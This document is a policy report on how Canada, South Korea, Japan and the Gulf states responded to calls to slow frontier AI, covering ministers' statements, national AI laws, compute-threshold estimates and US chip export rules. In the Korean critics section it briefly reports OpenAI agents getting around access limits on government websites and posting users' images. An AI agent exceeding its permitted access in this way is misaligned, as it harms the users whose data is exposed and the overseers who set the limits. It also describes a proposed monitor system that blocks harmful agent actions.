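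On 10 November a reporter asked the minister whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI. *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026) reports his answer. He said that regulators already had to approve products such as AI medical devices. His main concern was the frontier, where a system might "go rogue", and he listed three measures to address it: a planned digital regulator, C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the stability board. He then said, "To solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI", referring to the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, but his remedy requires development to continue.

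The European Commission went a little further than either government. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in a speech on 16 September, which Carney attended, that she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe could support their efforts "to pace the frontier". She was offering to help companies slow themselves down, and the offer does not commit France or Canada to anything.

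The search found no recommendation from a Canadian parliamentary committee on the pace of frontier AI. The press often ignores committee hearings, so this absence is weak evidence about what members or witnesses have said in them.

### Yoshua Bengio's influence

Much of Solomon's idea of better AI comes from Bengio, who won the Turing Award and founded the Montreal research institute Mila. Bengio oversaw the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts worked on, and runs the nonprofit LawZero. On 16 September Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero's work. Canada's share is C$150 million, according to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026), which is three times what Canada gave its safety institute in this year's strategy. When a reporter asked whether Canada was leading international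 safety efforts, Solomon cited this investment.

LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI. Bengio wants this system to estimate how likely a statement is to be true and to have no goals of its own, unlike the agents most companies are building. It could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability was too high. This might reduce the danger without slowing anyone down, so it suits a government that wants both safety and growth. But Scientist AI is still being researched, and a developer would have to choose, or be forced, to install it.

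The Canadian government has been more receptive to Bengio's research than to his views on limits. He signed both the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and its 2025 appeal against superintelligence. At the Ottawa meeting in June, he made an argument closer to the government's own, saying that safety was the only way to "truly reap the benefits of AI" and that countries like Canada could lose a lot if others used advanced systems maliciously or to dominate them economically.

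### Would a compute cap affect Mistral and Cohere?

Whether sovereign AI conflicts with a compute cap depends on the level of the cap and on how much compute the national companies use. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for each token. Cohere's Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion and uses them all. Neither company has published the number of training tokens. Developers of comparable open models have reported roughly 15 to 30 trillion, and the formula used for India's EKA-1 then gives

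Mistral Large 3: 6 × 41 billion × 15 to 30 trillion ≈ 4 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP

Command A: 6 × 111 billion × 15 to 30 trillion ≈ 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP

The compute estimate for Mistral's model can be checked against the company's hardware. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which have about the same peak speed as H100s. Running at 35% of that speed for 90 days, they would perform about 8 × 10^24 operations, just above the estimate. There is no similar check on Cohere's estimate, which is less reliable.

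Few advocates of a cap name a figure. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants a halt, proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a cap of 10^27. The table also includes three levels between these: the EU threshold, the estimated training compute of GPT-4 (the limit in the 2023 letter), and 10^26.

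| If a cap stood at (FLOP) | Mistral Large 3 | Command A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 10^25 (the EU threshold, used as a cap) | Allowed, narrowly | At or above the limit |
| 2 × 10^25 (about GPT-4's level) | Allowed | At or just below the limit |
| 10^26 | Allowed, with at least 14 times as much room | Allowed, with at least 5 times as much room |
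| 10^27 (Aguirre) | Allowed, with at least 140 times as much room | Allowed, with at least 50 times as much room |

A cap at 10^24 would outlaw the main products of both companies, and their governments would have good reason to object. A cap at 10^26 or above would not affect these models, but American developers have already passed 10^26. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26.

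Both models date from 2025, however, and the companies may since have trained larger ones. In June 2025 Mistral announced a data centre with 18,000 Nvidia chips, each with a peak speed about two and a half times that of an H100. If Mistral used all of them to train one model, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 74 days. It is unlikely to do this soon because it also has customers to serve, but a cap at 10^26 might begin to restrict it within a few years. Lifland prefers a cap on the total compute that a company devotes to research. If that cap were the same for every company, it would affect Mistral later still, because American companies have far more chips.

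To compete with the best American models, the coalition would probably have to train the open frontier model that Macron proposed at the UN with more than 10^26 operations, and perhaps more than 10^27. A cap at 10^26 would therefore forbid his most ambitious plan for independence, but it would not affect Mistral's existing models. In the statements found for this report, no French or Canadian minister named a compute limit they would accept.

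## Japan and South Korea: laws that promote AI

South Korea's ministers rejected a slower pace more openly than France's. On 16 September 2026, four days after Dario Amodei's appeal, the science minister wrote that his country could not risk slowing down. Japan's leaders did not answer the appeal directly. Both countries have AI laws meant mainly to promote the technology, and neither signed the Call for Control at its launch.

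### South Korea's refusal to slow down

Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, responded in a social media post whose title means "What AI needs is not speed control but speed responsibility". Ahn (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*, reports that Bae took several dangers seriously, including the investment race between leading companies and risks that are hard to predict. Bae wanted the government to speed up research and industrial use while putting effective safeguards in place.

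The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026) quotes him as writing, "We cannot afford to slow down the pace of AI development." He feared that the gap between countries with frontier models and those without would spread to industry, national security and economic growth. In his view, a leader that adjusts its pace is in a quite different position from a country that must catch up and create new markets at the same time.

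Like the Indian officials' argument, this is a reason not to slow down alone, but it is not an objection to an American slowdown, which would narrow the gap. By his own reasoning, Bae could have welcomed Amodei's proposal if it exempted Korean developers. Perhaps he doubted that the Americans would slow down, since Donald Trump had called AI safety concerns "a hoax" that same week.

The National AI Strategy Committee, which advises the president, discussed the question at a seminar on 1 October. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, accepted that progress had made AI more dangerous but said that South Korea needed safe frontier capability to become one of the world's top three AI powers. *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* (Park, 2026) describes the committee's plan as building the country's own models while speeding up verification and control even more. Both officials came from industry, where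 Bae ran LG's AI research institute and Ha led AI research at the internet company Naver. It is unsurprising that they see AI as a race, though they may still be right.

A search in early December found no response from President Lee Jae Myung himself to the September appeals. It covered Korean and English-language press reports from September and October and accounts of his budget speech on 2 November. In January he had told his advisers that the move to an AI society was unavoidable and that people must adapt quickly, according to KBS World's *Pemerintah Korsel Siapkan Langkah Antisipasi Terhadap Polarisasi Akibat AI*. He was talking about a union's resistance to humanoid robots at Hyundai, and he also warned that AI could widen inequality. Those remarks concern the adoption of AI, not how fast laboratories should train stronger models.

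### What happens above 10^26 FLOP in South Korea

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it supports the industry, for example with data centres, training data and help for start-ups. It also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and to manage risks and keep human oversight when they use AI in sensitive areas such as health care, hiring and lending.

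A separate article covers systems trained with very large amounts of compute, and the enforcement decree sets that amount at 10^26 FLOP. A developer above it must do the following:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- set up a way to monitor safety incidents and respond to them;
- send the results to the science ministry.

The developer does not need the ministry's permission to start or finish the training run. A developer who trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and met these requirements would break no rule, so the figure is a compute threshold rather than a cap.

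The decree narrows the duties further, to systems that also use the most advanced technology and could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world met the test. That is surprising, because Epoch AI had estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The officials may have relied on the extra conditions, or they may have counted only models whose developers publish their training compute, which most American companies don't do. In the second case, a developer could avoid the rules by not publishing its training compute, unless the ministry made its own estimates.

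Penalties are small and delayed. The minister can investigate a breach and order the company to stop or correct it, and a company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about $22,500. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours, which would cost $240 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The maximum fine is roughly 0.01% of that. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect, so no company should face one before late January 2027.

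A company might still comply to protect its reputation or its government contracts. Foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea only if they have at least a trillion won in worldwide sales, ten billion won in AI sales, or a million daily users in the country. OpenAI and Google are the most likely to qualify.

### Korean models and the chips on order

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build "sovereign" foundation models, lent them chips and data, and planned to eliminate the weakest at regular intervals. The target was 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. In the first round, in January 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver and the AI arm of the games company NCSoft. It judged Naver's model not independent enough because the model reused trained components from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. South Korea's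 test of sovereignty is stricter than Canada's, whose compute fund will pay half of a bill from an American provider.

None of the models in that round came near the legal threshold. The largest, SK Telecom's A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters but uses about 33 billion of them for each token, and its developers trained it on roughly 10 trillion tokens. The formula used earlier for India's EKA-1 gives

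6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a fifth of the European threshold. The teams have had most of a year to train larger models since then, but they would have needed fifty times as much compute to reach the Korean threshold of 10^26.

The chips on order could close that gap. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips over several years. The government's programme, Samsung, SK and Hyundai would each get up to 50,000, and Naver would get 60,000. The table's figures are again based on counting each chip as one H100 running at 35% of its peak speed, which is cautious because Nvidia's newer chips are faster.

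| What | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the 10^26 threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A.X K1 training run | 2 × 10^24 | One fiftieth |
| The government's 50,000 chips for 90 days | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 times |
| All 260,000 chips for 90 days | 7 × 10^26 | 7 times |

Nobody will use all 260,000 for one model, because the manufacturers want theirs for factories, robots and cars. The government's share alone would be enough to cross the threshold if it all went to one team.

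In his speech on 2 November, which The Korea Herald's *Lee vows bold investment in AI, future growth engines to boost* (2026) presents as a plan for economic growth, Lee promised bold investment in AI. Okaz's *كوريا ستضاعف إنفاقها على الذكاء الاصطناعي والرقائق بحلول عام 2027* reports that the 2027 budget would provide 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) for chips, data centres, AI in robots and machines, and other large projects. It also lists 4.7 trillion won for developing a frontier model with world-leading performance, which Lee called a national strategic asset. Parliament, where his party has a majority, still had to approve the budget.

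At the rental price assumed above, 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) would pay for nearly 15 runs of 10^26 FLOP. The real number would be lower, because staff, data and failed experiments also cost money. But a government that budgets on this scale evidently expects to exceed its own threshold. A worldwide cap at 10^26 would allow today's Korean models but forbid the one Lee wants next. India's officials could say that a pause required nothing of them, but Lee's government can't use that excuse now that it has committed to this project.

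### Korean critics on both sides

In *AI 속도전, 이제는 검증 경쟁이다*, a column in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, Min (2026) argues that a way to check companies' promises has been missing, and that louder warnings will not provide one. One of the column's examples is OpenAI's agents, which got around access limits on government websites and posted 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. OpenAI took about three months to tell the Australian government about the incident there.

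South Korea already has a law and an AI safety institute, which agreed in June to share methods with OpenAI for testing high-risk abilities. Min wants the government to settle how much access outside evaluators get, what counts as an incident and when a company must report it, and who is liable when a company breaks a safety promise. These gaps matter more than the level of the compute threshold. A duty to monitor incidents achieves little if a developer can decide what counts as one. Min does not ask for slower development and assumes it may well continue.

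When the law took effect, Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, said it contained almost nothing to protect citizens from AI, and the National Human Rights Commission thought the decree left the people most likely to be harmed without protection. Both were mainly concerned with the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and policing, so the stricter rules they want would barely affect the training of frontier models.

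Start-ups objected that the law went too far. A survey by the Startup Alliance, an industry body, found that 98% of AI start-ups had not properly prepared for it. Start-ups also complained that Korean firms of every size must comply, while foreign firms need a local representative only if they are large. The burden they describe comes from the vaguely defined rules on labelling and sensitive uses. No start-up trains models with anywhere near 10^26 FLOP, so these complaints are no reason to weaken the duties on very large models.

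A different objection came from abroad. In The Korea Times, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect called a slowdown the "precondition and immediate goal", because it would give time to develop ways to verify what companies do. He advised middle powers to stop building national champions and pool their research institutes and computing budgets in a shared programme modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. For South Korea, that would mean giving up sole ownership of the asset that Lee calls strategic. The country's 4.7 trillion won budget makes it a desirable partner but also reduces its need to join.

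### Japan's late and partial answer

A search in early December found no reply from Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, or its digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, to the September appeals. The search covered Japanese and English reports by the news agency Jiji Press, and the Japanese technology press. ASCII.jp's *OpenAIやAnthropicトップが異例の「AI減速」支持 トランプ氏は拒否、中国との競争を優先* (2026) reported the appeal and Trump's rejection of it without quoting any Japanese official. Parliamentary records might contain a reply that the press did not report.

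The two leaders' statements soon afterwards pointed towards faster adoption. On 1 October Takaichi told ministers that using high-performance AI across society was essential to her growth strategy, and ordered an action plan by the end of the year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Compile Action Plan for Spreading AI Use* (2026). Furukawa said in an interview published on 7 October that Japan could compete better with the United States and China through "narrow" AI, meaning systems for particular fields and for robots. He thought training data on the internet was nearly exhausted, which would favour countries with good private data, such as Japan's hospital records (*Digital Minister to Promote Narrow AI Development* (2026)).

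Takaichi spoke by video on 9 November at the meeting that produced the Paris Call. She named two threats to security, the misuse of frontier AI in cyberattacks and the loss of control over it. In her post, reproduced in ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026), she also wrote that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon. The post does not mention the speed of development.

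Japan probably did not sign the Paris Call. The Dutch government's list of 10 November includes Japan, but ASCII.jp reports that Tokyo decided against joining. The chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told reporters the same day that the government was still considering its response and that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage. elbalad.news' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدم* also reports that he said Japan chose not to sign. Kihara speaks for the Japanese government, so his account is better evidence than the Dutch list, and Japan is best counted as a non-signatory on that date.

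He was more willing to explain why Japan attended. According to Jiji Press' *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け＝仏主催会合にオンライン出席* (2026), he said the French invitation had arrived late the previous week and the government thought it important to present Japan's ideas.

### A Japanese law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. It creates an AI headquarters of cabinet ministers under the prime minister and requires the government to write a basic plan. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures. If an AI system harms people's rights, ministries can investigate and give the developer guidance or advice. Ignoring the advice carries no penalty under this law, though the developer could still be liable under others, such as those on privacy, copyright or hacking.

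Japan's law sets no compute threshold and doesn't require companies to test models or report incidents. A company could train a model of any size there without telling the government. The cabinet adopted the first basic plan in December 2025. The plan's goals are to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and to expand the Japan AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models but has no power over their developers.

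Six months later the government published a draft revision of the plan in response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. The draft proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse (Japan Herald, *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, 2026). In April the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, had called the heads of the central bank and the three largest banks to an emergency meeting about Mythos, where she said Japan "must prevail in this battle over AI" (News On Japan, *Japan Warns of AI 'Claude Mythos' Cyber Risks*, 2026). In May Takaichi called the search for weaknesses in Japanese systems a "race against time". Japan's leaders treated a dangerous foreign model as a reason to strengthen cyber defences, and none of them proposed limits on training such models.

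The rules could become stricter, since the law is under review, as Takaichi told the Paris meeting. A government council first met on 22 October and put the review on its agenda, along with questions such as who is bound by a contract made by an AI agent. The council will work out measures on AI governance only after New Year, according to Akinai (2026), in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理*, an article on a small news site. The council was also asking companies which existing rules get in their way.

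Outside experts on the council asked for a clear lead body for AI regulation and for Japanese sovereignty at every layer of AI, according to minutes summarised in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026). A lead body would be a modest step, but frontier developers in Japan currently have no single regulator. The public may want more than the experts do. In a survey the government cited while preparing the law, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing rules were enough to make it safe.

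### Money for Japanese models

Japan also spends heavily on the capacity that a low compute cap would restrict. The industry ministry's budget for the fiscal year that began in April 2026 set aside about ¥1.23 trillion for chips and AI, roughly four times the previous year's figure. About ¥387 billion of that was for domestic foundation models, data and AI for robots. The chip money includes support for Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make leading-edge chips in Hokkaido. Takaichi plans to designate the five years from April 2027 as a period of concentrated public and private investment in 17 sectors, including AI and chips.

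The ministry also planned to give about ¥1 trillion over five years to a new venture involving SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, to build a trillion-parameter model. Training it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens would take 0.9 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP if the model used every parameter for each token, and a tenth of that if it used a tenth of its parameters at a time. Depending on its design, Japan's main project could therefore land near the threshold for European duties or the higher one for Korean duties, but Japanese law would impose none in either case.

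This is hard to reconcile with Furukawa's preference for narrow AI. A country that specialised in robots and hospital software could accept a cap on the largest general models without losing much, especially if it could still buy existing ones. The trillion-parameter project suggests that the Japanese government does not want to rely on buying them.

### The Hiroshima Process

Japan's preferred form of international AI rules comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which dates from its G7 presidency in 2023. The process produced principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release (including by having testers attack their systems), publish what their models can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. Since 2025 developers have been able to report on how they follow the code through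 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Participation is voluntary, nobody checks the reports against what developers do, and the code has no threshold above which a developer must stop.

Takaichi told the November meeting that the process was a common basis for governing AI and that Japan would urge other countries to use it effectively. This may explain why Japan held back from signing the Paris Call, whose signatories undertake to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. Japan was still reviewing its own law, but the commitment would have required little of it, since each country decides its own standards. Japan may instead have wanted to keep its options open for its own summit.

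In other forums, too, governments preferred light rules or further discussion. On 2 September, ten days before Amodei's essay, G20 ministers, including Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, agreed to limit new AI rules to filling gaps in existing ones, according to Jiji Press' *ＡＩ開発規制を抑制＝Ｇ２０イノベーション相会議* (2026). On 20 October, the G7's digital ministers discussed frontier AI safety, and the chair's statement raised the possibility of a high-level expert group (Akinai, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, 2026).

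### Rivalry, industry and the American alliance

The Korean officials said their main reason was fear of falling behind, and their budget supports this. The same fear is milder in Japan. Furukawa wants to compete with the United States and China in areas where Japan has better data, and Takaichi talks more about adoption than about having the best model. A frontier limit would therefore conflict more with South Korea's plans than with Japan's.

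Industrial policy probably explains more of Japan's position. Its government has tied AI to growth, medical data and robots, and a law with low penalties suits the companies it hopes will invest. This policy is compatible with a halt limited to the largest models, but neither Japan nor South Korea has discussed that option in the statements found.

The American alliance is the hardest reason to assess, because no Japanese or Korean minister cited it when explaining a refusal and the evidence for it is circumstantial. In October 2025 both governments signed technology agreements with Washington that promise cooperation on "pro-innovation" AI policy. Both belong to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition that India later joined, and Japan joined a further effort with the United States and Britain in November (*Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026)).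 South Korea's 260,000 chips come from an American company and depend on American export policy, so its government has reason not to annoy a president who calls AI safety a hoax. Yet Canada and Britain, also close American allies, signed the Paris Call, so the alliance cannot be the whole explanation.

Dependence on the United States also gives both countries a reason to build their own models. Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time* (2026) reports that in May Japan's three largest banks were trying to get access to Mythos to find their own weaknesses. A month later Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models, so a bank that had built its defences around one of them would have suddenly lost access to it.

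| Government | What it said or did about halting or slowing | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | Science minister and the strategy committee's vice-chair rejected slowing (16 September and 1 October); duties above 10^26 FLOP since January | Opposes a slower pace; supports testing and reporting |
| Japan | No answer to the September appeals found; supported cooperation on risk assessment (9 November) | Supports testing and reporting; has said nothing on a slower pace |

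South Korea refuses because it is behind, so its position might soften if the countries ahead of it stopped first. Neither Bae nor Ha said what Seoul would do if Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, and the search found no sign that anyone had asked Takaichi about this.

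## The Gulf states and American limits on chip exports

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import through 2027. Apart from the controls on China and other adversaries, this was the closest any measure has come to a national compute cap.

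The ceiling never stopped a shipment. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a note by the law firm Steptoe. The reactions below are therefore to a planned limit.

### Three groups of countries

The diffusion rule sorted countries by how much Washington trusted them with the technology. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares the groups to first class, coach and no ticket.

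| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 close allies | France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Norway, Finland, Ireland, United Kingdom | No limit |
| Middle group, about 150 countries | India, Brazil, Singapore, Pakistan, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa | A quota for each country |
| Barred group | China, Russia, Iran, DR Congo, Somalia | Washington would normally refuse |

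Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists eight African Union members in the barred group: the Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe. They were included because the rule reused an American list of countries under arms embargoes, not because of their AI industries. Under the rule, DR Congo could not have bought these chips at all, and its foreign minister later objected to developing countries being "mere users" of AI.

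### How the quota worked

The copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists an allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for each country in the middle group for 2025 to 2027. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,824 units, so each country's allocation equaled about 50,000 H100s.

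Faster chips would have used up the allocation sooner. An executive at an American chip company put the limit at roughly 17,000 next-generation chips, according to Chaudhuri and Mohanty's *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (2025). American officials would presume that an export licence should be granted until a country reached its allocation, after which their policy was to refuse. Chips delivered before 2025 and weaker models such as Nvidia's H20 did not count towards the allocation, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025).

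There were also several legal ways to exceed 50,000, which White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists:

- A government that aligned its export controls, energy and security policies with Washington's could double its quota to 100,000.
- A local company that met American security standards could apply for an allocation of its own, up to 320,000 chips over two years.
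- An approved company from the United States or a close ally could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one country.
- A buyer could order up to about 1,700 chips without a licence.

Approved companies' chips did not count against the host country's quota, according to the Commerce Department export bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The quota in effect limited buyers whom Washington had not vetted. A country could host far more computing power than 50,000 H100s if it accepted American companies or American security rules.

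Companies could not easily avoid the limits by renting chips abroad either. The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, a level the administration believed no existing model had reached when the rule appeared. Washington would normally refuse to let a company based outside the allied group receive such weights. It also told cloud providers to treat a request from such a company for help training a model of that size as a warning sign.

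### What 50,000 chips could train

With the formula and the assumptions used for the other countries (10^15 operations a second per chip, 35% of peak speed, 90 days), the quota comes to

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

or 1.3 × 10^26 with the H100's exact peak speed. This is more than 13 times the European Union's threshold and just above South Korea's. It is also about seven times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so a middle-group country could have trained a model of that size in about two weeks.

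It would have fallen well short of the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, one of the largest public estimates for any model. Newer American models may have taken more, but their developers rarely publish figures. The table shows how long a training run of Grok 4's size would take with different chip allocations, if a country or company used every chip for that run.

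| Allocation | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time for a run of Grok 4's size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country quota | 50,000 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 11 months |
| Doubled quota | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 5 to 6 months |
| Approved local company, by 2027 | 320,000 | 8.7 × 10^26 | 7 to 8 weeks |

Eleven months is a long time to use every advanced chip in a country, and hospitals, banks and universities would have wanted some of them. The limit in the third row is much looser. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), by an Indian think tank, says an approved Indian company could have built a cluster three times the size of xAI's 100,000-chip Colossus, then the largest publicly known. The rule therefore limited training strictly in countries without an approved company and loosely in the few that might get one.

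### Objections from India, the Gulf and Africa

India's government reacted cautiously in public. Three days after the announcement, officials speaking anonymously said that several ministries, including commerce and IT, were "evaluating the impact", according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025). The president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry body, expected little short-term effect but feared that uncertainty over licences would hinder large projects.

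In January 2025 he had reason to be relaxed about the short term, because the IndiaAI Mission was aiming for just over 10,000 GPUs, a fifth of the quota. By June 2026 it had more than 45,000. If all of them had arrived after 2024 and each counted as an H100, this one programme would have used nine-tenths of India's allocation.

The sharper criticism came from outside the government. Chaudhuri and Mohanty describe an April 2025 meeting of companies, lawyers, researchers, and officials from India and the United States. The predominant view in India was that the rule would hold back American data centres there and make it harder to develop models. The participants still agreed with its aim of stopping smuggling and the offshoring of training to adversaries. They asked Washington to raise the limits, based on a country's population, use of AI and friendliness to the United States, rather than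 abolish them.

After the withdrawal, the Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) argued that the rule would have undermined India's aim of strategic autonomy in technology and moved talent and investment to countries without a quota. The paper also suggested that the government could now rethink its own GPU purchases, because Indian companies could buy all the chips they needed. That advice looks weaker since Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

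A brief search found no official Gulf statement on the rule. The complaint on the region's behalf came from a seller, Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, urged Trump to loosen the limits on the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and others (Combs, 2025, *Microsoft urges Trump to loosen AI chip restrictions for UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Microsoft had a large stake in the outcome, as did Nvidia and Oracle, which lobbied hardest. Brookings objected in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* that Washington would create an artificial scarcity and then let a few American companies distribute the chips.

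The search did not cover African governments, so it cannot show whether any objected. Most had little immediate reason to. According to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), the rule mainly affected the few countries able to build major AI data centres. For most African states in the middle group, 50,000 chips was far more than anyone there planned to buy, though a government could still resent being placed in a lower group than Belgium.

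"Fought" overstates what these governments did. The firmest official protest in January 2025 probably came from the European Commission, which said it was concerned about the treatment of the 17 EU members in the middle group.

### Chips, data centres and American conditions

The Gulf had dealt with American chip controls before the diffusion rule. In 2023 the Biden administration began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because it feared that Chinese institutions would get access to them there. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner to obtain chips, in a deal that took months to negotiate. An observer quoted in AGBI's *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (2025) saw the diffusion rule as an extension of that deal into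 a general system. Gulf governments may have said so little about the rule partly because G42 had already made many of the required concessions.

Trump replaced the general system with separate deals. During his visit to the Gulf in May 2025, he announced multibillion-dollar AI agreements, including one with the UAE for a campus in Abu Dhabi that American companies would run. *Trump Finalizes AI Chip Deals with UAE and Saudi Arabia*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the UAE deal at 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Each year's supply would be ten times the old three-year quota, but the figure comes from press reports, and the approvals known so far are much smaller. The same summary describes $600 billion of Saudi money as a commitment to AI infrastructure. The White House announced that sum as Saudi investment in the United States across many industries, so it is weak evidence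 of spending on Saudi data centres.

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. If a GB300 is equivalent to two and a half H100s, each approval comes to about 87,500 H100-equivalents. That is 1.75 times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a whole country, but little more than a quarter of the 320,000 that G42 could have sought as an approved company. The Gulf companies may therefore have gained less from the rule's withdrawal than the headlines of May 2025 implied.

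The approvals came with conditions on security and reporting. In the May agreement, the UAE had also promised to bring its security rules closer to Washington's and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) presents the sales as part of a "Compute Diplomacy" in Trump's second term. None of the conditions described in these sources limits the size of the models anyone may train.

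Qatar started later. Its telecoms company Ooredoo signed an AI agreement with Nvidia in 2024, and in December 2025 Qai, a company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $20 billion venture with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield to build AI infrastructure.

These countries attract data centres with cheap power, few obstacles to building and generous incentives, the reasons CSIS gives for such places in general. War is the main drawback. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, acknowledged in November 2026 that regional conflict had changed some of the country's plans. The UAE intends to designate data centres as critical infrastructure and protect them in wartime. He added that politicians elsewhere had lost elections over data centres, whereas "here, we're doubling down on building infrastructure", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE AI minister Al Olama sees industry consolidating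 into a few major* (2026).

### What a worldwide cap would cost the Gulf

A cap on training runs would barely affect the UAE's own models. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president who heads its state research council, says the council's Technology Innovation Institute first competed at the frontier and then turned to smaller, specialised systems. The largest model in its Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). If training used 15 to 30 trillion tokens, as for comparable open models, it took about 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which even a cap at the European threshold would allow.

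The Emirates' business of renting out data centres is much more exposed to a compute cap. With its planned 20 million H100-equivalents, the Abu Dhabi campus could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 40 hours. Developers would not need a campus that size to train models under a cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

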